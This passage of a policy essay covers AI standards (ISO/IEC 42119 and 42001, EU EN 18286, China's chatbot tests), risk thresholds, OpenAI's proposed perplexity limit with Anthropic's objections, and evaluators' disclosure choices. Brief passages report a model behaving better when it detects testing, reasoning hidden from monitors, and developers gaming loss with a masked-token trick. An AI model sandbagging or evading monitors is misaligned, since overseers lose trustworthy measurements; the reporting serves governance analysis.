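Part 2 of the 42119 series applies an older set of software-testing standards to AI. Testers identify a system's risks and use them to choose suitable tests (ISO/IEC, 2025). For example, if a program that reads X-rays might work only on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, they could test it on images from other hospitals. Part 3 covers ways of checking a system, including simulation and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has a given property. It has taken longer than Part 2, and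 a second version of its final draft reached the approval stage in February (ISO/IEC, 2026).

Both parts cover testing procedure. They do not supply a common set of hacking tasks or a rule for how to count ten attempts at each task, so two institutes could follow both parts and still publish scores that are not comparable.

ISO/IEC 42001 is even less specific about tests. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A company can earn a certificate even if its model would do badly on a safety test.

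### Why Europe wrote its own

A European standard can have a legal effect that an ISO/IEC standard lacks. The European Commission asks two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard in support of a law, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the text. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the AI Act and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but must then show by other means that it complies with the law.

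JTC 21's policy, according to its dashboard, is to use international texts wherever possible, to limit divergence and save time. By August 2024 it had adopted the ISO/IEC standards on terminology and risk-management guidance, among others, and was developing standards on logging and language processing jointly with SC 42. But it declined joint work on risk management and trustworthiness, because of what ETUC calls "the specificities of the European context". The Commission would not give ISO/IEC 42001 the presumption of conformity, according to the same dashboard.

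European and international standards differ mainly in whose risk a company has to manage. The AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. *AI Risk Management*, a description of the European draft standard by the German standards body DIN, states that the draft is not for managing risks to organisations themselves. International management standards deal largely with those risks.

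Suppose a fault causes a hiring program to wrongly reject 1,000 applicants. Two of them sue and win €20,000 each, and fixing the fault would cost €200,000. A company that counted only its own losses would not fix it, because the lawsuits cost just €40,000, but it probably would if it counted the harm to all 1,000 applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for organisations to assess how their AI affects people, but it gives them much more freedom than the EU AI Act does to decide what to do about those effects.

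Europe's first AI standard with legal effect, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the systems a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules. It draws on ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) says that for companies already using 42001, the new standard maps their existing systems to the Act's duties. These companies have less to do than those starting from nothing, but they still have to find and fill the gaps.

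These European standards cover high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, not the general-purpose models that the AI safety institutes mostly test. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice instead, but it gives them no presumption of conformity.

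### Late standards and a later law

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one, in August 2025. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had warned in 2024 that the committees were struggling to agree on what the standards should cover. Adam Leon Smith, who edited the quality-management standard, also blamed limited resources and legal requirements that no international project had addressed. In another account, he described heated disputes over working methods and who could take part.

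In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on their AI standards, aiming to have them ready by the end of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If countries approved a draft in the public enquiry, the committee would skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next edition.

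That now looks unlikely for all of them. EN 18286 came out in July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was the only one in legal effect when the Parliament updated its briefing a week later. Germany was still collecting comments on the risk-management draft until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

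The delay in standards also changed the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk systems should start only once standards or other support were available. Companies' experts help write the standards, so this could have rewarded companies for stalling, although the proposal also set latest possible start dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead set fixed dates. Rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The regulation, which cites late standards among its reasons, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of rules would have applied.

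A small drafting group may save months, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see who settled a disputed point. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that concerns about openness had reached the EU's complaints body by November.

### China's tests and the international texts

China has taken part in SC 42 from the start. It hosted the committee's first full meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, and Diab worked for the Chinese company Huawei when he became chair. China has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, GB/T 45081-2024. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory.

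China, however, wrote its own rules for testing chatbots. A national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in 2024, and a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

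This is much closer to a usable common test than anything in the 42119 series, because it sets sample sizes and pass marks. Other governments are unlikely to adopt it as it stands, since its first group of risks covers violations of "core socialist values", including inciting people to overthrow the state. Compliance is formally voluntary, but Chinese regulators use these requirements when deciding whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public.

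China has therefore adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, while keeping control over what chatbots may say. It gives up little by adopting the standard, which does not specify which answers are acceptable.

### Who pays to adapt

Suppose 1,000 European companies follow a European standard and 1,000 companies elsewhere follow an ISO/IEC one. Switching to the other standard costs a company €100,000, and following both costs €150,000.

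| | Cost to European companies | Cost to the others |
|---|---|---|
| All use the European standard | €0 | €100 million |
| All use the ISO/IEC standard | €100 million | €0 |
| All keep up with both | €150 million | €150 million |

Both groups would be better off with either shared standard than keeping up with two. But each would save €100 million if the other had to switch, as in the earlier game with rival favourites. Both shared standards are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that neither group can do better without the other doing worse. A compromise that cost each group €50 million would also be on the frontier, but someone would have to negotiate it.

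Stephen Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that governments negotiating international communications mostly disagreed about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, and that their relative power explained the outcome. In his account, a powerful state can decide who takes part, set the rules (including who moves first), or change the payoffs. States can have power even without wealth. Developing countries won better terms on radio frequencies partly because they had votes in the international telecommunications body and could interfere with other countries' signals.

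*Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) puts more weight on how countries organise their own standards work. European countries usually have one national body that passes information between companies and international committees. The United States has hundreds of standards organisations, many of them competitors. Europeans therefore tend to learn about proposals earlier and present a single position, while Americans arrive late and have to adapt to a text others wrote. *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology* (Büthe and Mattli) similarly found that ISO and IEC procedures reward early involvement. Büthe and Mattli went further in *The New Global Rulers*, arguing that influence over these standards does not depend on a state's economic power.

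Krasner's theory explains Europe's legal standards better. Only European national bodies vote in JTC 21, the EU passed its law before other large markets had a comparable one, and the presumption of conformity makes the European text more valuable to anyone who wants to sell in the EU. Europe could turn down ISO/IEC 42001 because foreign companies want access to its market. But this power did not help JTC 21 finish its standards on time.

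On Mattli and Büthe's theory, Europe should have got what it wanted from SC 42 in the first place. The dashboard lists editors from Austria, France, Germany and the UK, which suggests some European influence. However, it covers only projects that matter to JTC 21, and two of the four editors worked for American companies. Europe was also at a disadvantage on 42001 because SC 42 published it in December 2023, before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act, so European delegates had to negotiate without knowing exactly what their own law would require. This supports the idea that early information matters, although Europe lacked it in this case.

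The Americans seem to have drawn a similar lesson. In 2025 NIST began a project to write "zero drafts", early versions of standards to offer to standards bodies, with AI testing as one of the subjects. If delegates start from an American draft, anyone who wants something different has to argue for changing it.

### Where enforcement comes in

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also favour international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on a relevant international standard if one exists, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate goal. Peru used this rule to challenge the EU, which allowed only one European species to carry the name "sardines". An international food standard allowed names such as "Peruvian sardines" for other species. The WTO ruled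 in Peru's favour in 2002, and the EU changed its labelling law the next year.

A similar case over AI would be harder to win. The agreement covers goods, and how far it applies to a model that people use over the internet is unclear. The EU could also argue that ISO/IEC 42001 does not do enough to protect fundamental rights. Since the end of 2019, the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases, so a government that loses can often block the ruling by appealing. The EU and China have agreed to use a substitute appeals process for disputes between them, but the United States has not joined that process.

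Customers can enforce a standard too. A company usually has to pass an annual audit to keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and may lose contracts if it fails. Under EU procurement law, public buyers must cite European standards ahead of international ones in their specifications, although they must accept an equivalent. Anthropic obtained a 42001 certificate in January 2025, when no law required one. Such certificates probably reassure customers, but they provide little evidence of whether companies want their test results to be comparable.

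The duties in the AI Act are not self-enforcing. A company can save money by neglecting risks that fall on other people, which is a collaboration problem, so the EU imposes fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the EU does not fine a company for ignoring EN 18286 alone. The company loses the presumption of conformity and has to prove its compliance in another way. The choice of standard is therefore self-enforcing for the company, but only because governments created the duty and the presumption. In the terms used earlier, this made *c* larger, and nobody knows how large it would otherwise be.

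China's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence that convergence enforces itself, because no foreign regulator required it, although China might have adopted the text because it was ready to use. The delay to the AI Act could provide more evidence. EN 18286 is already in force, but the high-risk rules it supports do not start until December 2027. Companies that adopt the standard before then may only be preparing for the law, so adoption by companies that sell nothing in Europe would be stronger evidence.

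## Agreeing on how to measure risk and on how much risk to accept

EN 18286 and the ISO/IEC testing standards do not specify how dangerous a model is allowed to be. Somebody still has to decide which test results are bad enough to stop a release, and two governments can disagree about that even if they agree completely about the tests.

### One result, two decisions

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes uplift studies that simulate large parts of an attack. Suppose two governments run one together, in which novices try to break into a simulated hospital's computers, and both governments accept the finding that the model raises the novices' success rate from 10% to 15%.

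To turn it into a risk, they have to estimate how many people would try this and how much damage each success would do. Suppose they also agree that 200 novices would try each year, that successful attacks would therefore rise from 20 to 30, that each would do €1 million in damage, and that the model would bring €50 million a year in benefits. Government 1 permits the release because the benefits exceed the €10 million in extra damage. Government 2 refuses because it never lets a product cause more than five extra attacks on hospitals a year, whatever its benefits. More testing would not resolve the disagreement, because they already agree on everything a test can measure.

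Real results are less certain, and governments can also differ over how to handle that uncertainty. With 200 volunteers in each group, the 95% range for that five-point increase is about −1.5 to 11.5 points. A government that requires proof of harm before blocking a model would permit this one, while a government that requires proof of safety would not. The testers would need nearly 700 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 15%. The Network's July 2026 guidance addresses none of these issues because it leaves out how to interpret results.

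Governments also face different incentives on the two questions. Suppose each of ten countries can release a model that earns it 50, and each release causes 80 of harm, spread evenly over all ten. A country that releases its model alone gains 50 and suffers 8, so it comes out 42 ahead. If all ten release their models, each gains 50 and suffers 80, so each ends up 30 behind. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared test doesn't change it. If each release harmed only the country that made it, the countries would not need to agree on how much risk to accept.

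### Hormones in beef

Even when most of the harm falls within the country that accepts the risk, differences in how much risk countries accept can cause trade disputes. American farmers give cattle hormones that make them grow faster, and laboratories anywhere can measure how much remains in the meat. In 1995 the UN food standards body, which also wrote the sardine standard, voted 33 to 29 to adopt limits below which it considered the residues safe. Europe had banned imports of hormone-treated beef in 1989 and kept the ban, because it would accept no added risk from the hormones.

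WTO rules on food safety let each member choose its own level of protection but require it to base its measures on a risk assessment. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that Europe had not based its ban on hormone-treated beef on such an assessment. The next year, the EU's scientific advisers concluded that one of the hormones, oestradiol, could cause cancer and that they could not set a safe dose. The United States rejected this and put tariffs on $116.8 million worth of European goods a year. A 2009 deal gave hormone-free American beef a larger import quota, and the ban is still in place.

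The EU needed scientific reasons to defend the ban at the WTO, and could not simply say that Europeans disliked the risk. A disagreement about how much risk to accept therefore also became one about how much risk there was.

### Thresholds since Seoul

A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or government has said it will act. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless reduced, "would be deemed intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to choose its own thresholds and publish them before the Paris summit of February 2025. METR counted 12 companies with published policies by March 2025, including two that were not among the original 16.

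Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They wanted proposals ready for the Paris summit. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and governments do not appear to have agreed on any since. Aviation regulators, by comparison, use a limit of about one failure per billion flight hours for system failures that would destroy an airliner.

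The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an official rule on how much risk to accept. For each of the Code's four main risks, a company that signs must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk meets the company's own criteria. The Code does not set the tiers itself, so two signatories could choose very different ones and both comply, as long as they can justify them to the EU's AI Office.

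California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be.

### Two companies, one risk

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks from 2025 both have a threshold for helping non-experts make biological weapons.

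| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" |
| How much help | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "significantly help" |
| Compared with what | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated |
| To do what | "create known biological or chemical threats" | "create/obtain and deploy" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |

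Nobody can say which threshold is stricter, because "meaningful" and "significantly" could each mean one percentage point or thirty. Two other differences suggest that a model would reach OpenAI's threshold first, though this ambiguity could easily outweigh them. OpenAI's threshold counts help with making a weapon, while Anthropic's also requires help with using it. OpenAI also compares the model with the tools of 2021. Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time with those tools, 14% with today's internet and 15% with the model. The model adds five points by OpenAI's baseline but only one point over what people can already do.

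Anthropic had trouble applying its own threshold. In a trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored an average of 25% with the internet alone and 63% with the model. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule that out, so it added the safeguards.

Both companies have also made allowance for competitors. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training when its safeguards fell short, and its chief science officer told *TIME* that stopping would not really help anyone. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would be expected to behave this way, so it does not show that the companies disagree about the risks.

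### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank regulators agreed on a minimum level of capital, but then let the banks measure much of the risk themselves. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, set the minimum for international banks. Their capital (roughly, the owners' money available to absorb losses) had to equal at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary business loan had a weight of 100%, so €100 million of these loans required €8 million of capital. The committee meant the common minimum to prevent a country from giving its banks an advantage by letting them hold less capital.

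From 2004, new Basel rules allowed large banks to calculate many of the weights with their own models, if their national regulator approved. A bank whose model gave those business loans a weight of 40% needed only €3.2 million to meet the 8% minimum. In 2013 the committee published a study of how 32 banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. It found that differences in method could move a bank's capital ratio by up to two percentage points either way from a 10% benchmark.

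The committee agreed on a partial remedy in 2017. Banks can still use their models, but their total weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. A bank with only those business loans would therefore need at least €5.8 million. AI developers have more freedom than the banks had, because the EU Code lets them choose the tiers as well as run many of the tests.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

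In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested that developers should agree on both a measure and a limit. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing developers by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A speech recognition group introduced the score in 1977, and researchers have used it since.

Before each token, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, or (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39)/4 = 1.04. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.8, so the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token 50% would have a loss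 of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI measured loss on test data from its own code after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model in that range gives the right token a geometric mean probability of about 50%, up from 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring their models.

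A small change in the limit would matter considerably. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and reach 0.68 another month and a half later. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would take nearly a year and a half.

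Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for proof of safeguards before each further step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That description is a little harsh for an opening offer but accurate about the level, which OpenAI left for society to decide.

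### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own losses since 2023. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures that Kaplan used. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The last column applies a hypothetical ban on any loss below 0.89.

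| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Would the limit block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No |

The limit would block GPT-4.5 and allow two models that score higher. A regulator who wants to cap capability needs an upper bound on it, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities "but not an upper bound".

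Loss can also mislead about text prediction itself. Veličković (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, warns against blindly trusting perplexity when choosing between models. Suppose the right answer to a question is ten tokens long. Model A assigns 99% probability to nine of them but only 10% to the one that matters, for a perplexity of about 1.3. Model B assigns 70% to all ten, for a perplexity of about 1.4. Model A has the lower, and so better, perplexity but will probably get the answer wrong.

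The second drawback is that developers can easily make loss look worse. A developer under this limit would cheat to make its model look less capable, much as carmakers cheated to make their cars look clean. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan mentions changes to the last part of pretraining and to the training objective, among other methods, and points out that customers do not pay for a low loss. A crude trick would be to train a model to give a meaningless token 10% of the probability at every step, then remove that token when people use the model. This would multiply the measured probability of every right token by 0.9 and add about 0.105 to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would score 0.795 and look weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, while its users got the full model.

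An auditor would catch that trick quickly, but some choices that affect loss are innocent. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 90 on the same passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that such adjustments were not hard. Still, people outside the field had little reason to care how a company splits up words until that choice could affect who was allowed to train.

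Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic scored four recent models for misaligned behaviour, and the smallest scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. This is only weak support for the objection, because the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning where monitors can't read it.

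### Whose measure sets the limit

The companies agree on more of the facts than their dispute suggests. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki had already raised, including comparisons between companies and progress outside pretraining. Most of Kaplan's case concerns what would happen if companies had to comply with a limit based on the number. A measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target, and economists call this tendency Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

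Anthropic would rather track several measures together, including a general capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to fake a low capability score without making its product worse, but outsiders would find Anthropic's current version hard to check. *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on an Anthropic model card, describes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and warns that the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

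The published figures give little reason to suspect Anthropic of backing the measure that suits it. Its unreleased November model scores 186.3 on its own index, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, so a cap at 180 would stop Anthropic's best model and allow OpenAI's best public one. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and has no score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

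Lawmakers have already had trouble with a simpler measure, the amount of computing used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were assuming progress would come from larger pretraining runs. Anthropic has now disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Better training methods made the measure a less reliable guide to capability, without any developer having to cheat.

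### What a shared measure can still do

The best reply to all this is that governments and companies can't enforce a limit they can't measure, so they may as well start by measuring. METR has already used OpenAI's figures to estimate how fast progress had accelerated, and Kaplan used them to argue against OpenAI's own proposal. The figures also let the two companies argue about how to handle o3, when they could otherwise have argued indefinitely about whether loss tracks capability.

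Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm, even though companies could game it. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming and the industry to improve the rule over time. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data, which would remove one of the main obstacles to comparing companies. Experience with the bank rules partly supports this view. Because all the banks reported the same kind of ratio, regulators could see that the banks' models disagreed, although the committee took another four years to agree on a floor.

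But today's figures may be unusually trustworthy because no limit depends on them yet. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some secrecy by publishing, but neither would have had to stop training if its loss had been lower. Once a limit applies, auditors will need to see the training code and data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change in how its models split text. Outsiders can't tell from a chart whether it does. Both companies have promised to let outside evaluators work on site, which would help.

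Even with better measurement, the temptation to break the limit would remain and could grow. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. If research continued at the pace of 2026 while everyone stopped at a loss of 0.70, a company that broke the agreement after a year might be able to train a model to a loss of about 0.54. In the earlier condition, *g* would rise every month the agreement held.

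Both companies have shown some restraint without an agreement. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A shared limit would require more restraint, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take to develop the monitoring that would allow companies to go past it.

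## What evaluators disclose and withhold

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue about perplexity because both had published their figures. Governments keep many of their AI test results secret, and a common method gives them little reason to stop. A government that uses a shared test but hides its own results can still read everything the others publish. It therefore loses almost no compatibility by hiding a result (*c* is about zero), so even a small gain from secrecy makes hiding it worthwhile.

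A common method may even make governments more secretive. A shared test lets anyone rank a domestic model against foreign ones, so a poor score does more damage than it would if institutes used incompatible tests. The Network's joint exercises avoided this problem by not disclosing which model received which score.

### Two governments with their own companies to protect

Suppose two governments have each tested their own companies' models. Each gains 5 from seeing the other's results, because it learns about risks its own tests missed. Each loses 3 by publishing its own results: 1 because its companies lose sales when customers learn of their models' weaknesses, 1 because foreign rivals learn about the models' capabilities, and 1 because test tasks become useless once they are public.

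| | Government 2 publishes | Government 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Government 1 publishes | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| Government 1 withholds | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

Each government's payoff is 3 higher if it withholds, whatever the other does, so both withhold and get nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma even if they use the same tests.

Repeating the game helps less than it did in the earlier example. The same threat of permanent retaliation would keep both governments publishing only if they valued the next round at least 60% as much as the present one. But a government can't retaliate for a hidden result it doesn't know exists. If finding out took four rounds, the threshold would rise to 88%.

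Publishing can also benefit the government that does it, as Singapore's institute found when it shared its logs in the pilot exercise. If such benefits were worth more than 3, the dilemma would disappear. They are most likely to be that large when a government publishes mistakes in method, and least likely when it publishes a serious flaw in a leading company's newest model.

### Why silence might not last

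Economists have a well-known argument that secrecy of this kind should end on its own. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) consider sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it. If such a seller discloses nothing, buyers assume the seller is hiding something.

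Suppose four developers score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a safety test, where higher is better. Customers know that all four have a score, and they judge any developer that withholds its score by the average of the withheld scores.

| Scores of the developers still silent | Average | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30 | 60 | The developer with 90 |
| 70, 50, 30 | 50 | The developer with 70 |
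| 50, 30 | 40 | The developer with 50 |
| 30 | 30 | Nobody |

The developer with 70 would also gain by disclosing in the first round, but the result is the same. Only the developer with 30 has no reason to disclose, and customers work out its score anyway, so every score becomes known without a law requiring publication. Applied to governments, the argument implies that allies would assume the worst about a country that publishes nothing on its own companies' models, which would push it to publish.

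If disclosure costs each developer 15, the developer with 90 still discloses, because 90 − 15 = 75 is more than the 60 that customers would assume if it stayed silent. The developer with 70 then discloses too, because 55 is more than 50. But the developer with 50 would be left with 35, which is less than the 40 that customers assume if it says nothing, so it stays silent, as does the developer with 30. Customers therefore overrate the worst developer and underrate the second-worst. If disclosure cost 35, no developer would disclose.

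### Silence about AI models

Disclosure in AI testing usually has drawbacks. Publishing the tasks spoils them for testing later models, and publishing a successful attack may help someone repeat it. These drawbacks tend to be greatest for the most worrying results.

The argument also requires outsiders to know that a result exists. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that results can stay secret if they don't. Suppose each of the four developers has only a 50% chance of having a score, customers can't tell which ones do, and disclosure is free. The developers with 90 and 70 disclose if they have scores. On average, the silent group then includes two untested developers, with an expected score of 60 each. The developers with 50 and 30 each have a 50% chance of being tested and joining that group. The group's average score is therefore (2 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 +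 0.5 × 30)/3, or about 53. The developer with 50 prefers to stay silent, because customers may think its model hasn't been tested.

In January 2026 an MP asked whether the UK institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister's reply that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. The institute aims to publish results where it can, but when it publishes nothing about a model, readers can't tell whether the results were bad, the results were too sensitive to publish, or the institute never had the model.

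It isn't always clear what counts as a good score. A high score on a hacking test may attract customers who want to find holes in their own software but alarm regulators. In Grossman and Milgrom's models, sellers all want buyers to believe their product is good, whereas an AI developer may want to look powerful to investors and harmless to governments. Developers also have dozens of scores, so they can publish several flattering ones and appear open.

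Finally, real audiences are less suspicious than the theory requires. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in American supermarkets before and after nutrition labels became compulsory. Low-fat dressings already had labels, but most of the fattier ones did not. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell once the law required labels, so shoppers had apparently not assumed the worst. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports a similar result from laboratory experiments. Players who held low numbers often kept them secret, and other players overestimated the hidden numbers.

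### Advice on what to share

In July 2026, Canada's institute took up one of the San Diego meeting's open questions in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from ISED, the Canadian industry ministry. The paper treats openness as the default and recommends that evaluators explain, at a minimum, the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

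The paper then lists three things to withhold: dangerous material in the test tasks, attack methods that criminals could copy, and test sets that could leak into training data. How much to withhold depends on the audience. The last column applies the advice to a new jailbreak.

| Audience | What it should get | A new jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand the result, without help for criminals | A general description of the test |
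| Trusted bodies, such as other governments' institutes | More sensitive details, under controls | The method, over a secure channel |
| The developer | Detailed findings, including weaknesses | The method, so that it can fix the problem |

All three of the paper's reasons for withholding information protect the public. They don't include protecting a company's reputation or a country's technological lead. But the paper leaves the decision to withhold to the evaluator and doesn't suggest that anyone should check it.

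Thurnherr (2025) was franker about national interests. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* considers what the British and American institutes, as those closest to the leading developers, should share with the rest of the Network. It weighs the benefits against two main risks: that companies will stop trusting an institute that passes on their secrets, and that leaks will help criminals or rival states.

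| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the Network by default |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation standards | Detailed evaluation methods | Test results on unreleased models |
| Software, such as Inspect | Test results after a model's release | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of AI incidents | Forecasts of future capabilities | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

What evaluators disclose and withhold largely follows the line between the two games. Institutes gain when others adopt their standards and software, so they can share those easily. Disclosing results on an unreleased model could make a company lose its lead, but the results become less sensitive once the model is on sale. Detailed methods are harder to classify because a criminal could follow the same instructions that evaluators use to get a model to show a dangerous ability. Two institutes may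 therefore be unable to agree fully on some methods even if neither has a company to protect.

Thurnherr suggested that Britain and America might still share the most sensitive information with individual allies. The two countries tested unreleased models together in 2024. But Thurnherr acknowledged that the sorting reflects conditions that can change. For instance, an institute with the legal power to demand information would have less need to worry about losing companies' trust.

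### The unpublished American framework

Thurnherr listed evaluation standards, including the question of which models to test, among the things to share by default. The US government has since kept its own answer to that question secret.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that told officials to design a voluntary pre-release review of the most advanced American models. The White House said it had finished the framework for this review by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the government would get access to a model for up to 30 days. The order classifies the process for measuring a model's hacking ability and the threshold above which a model falls under the framework, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

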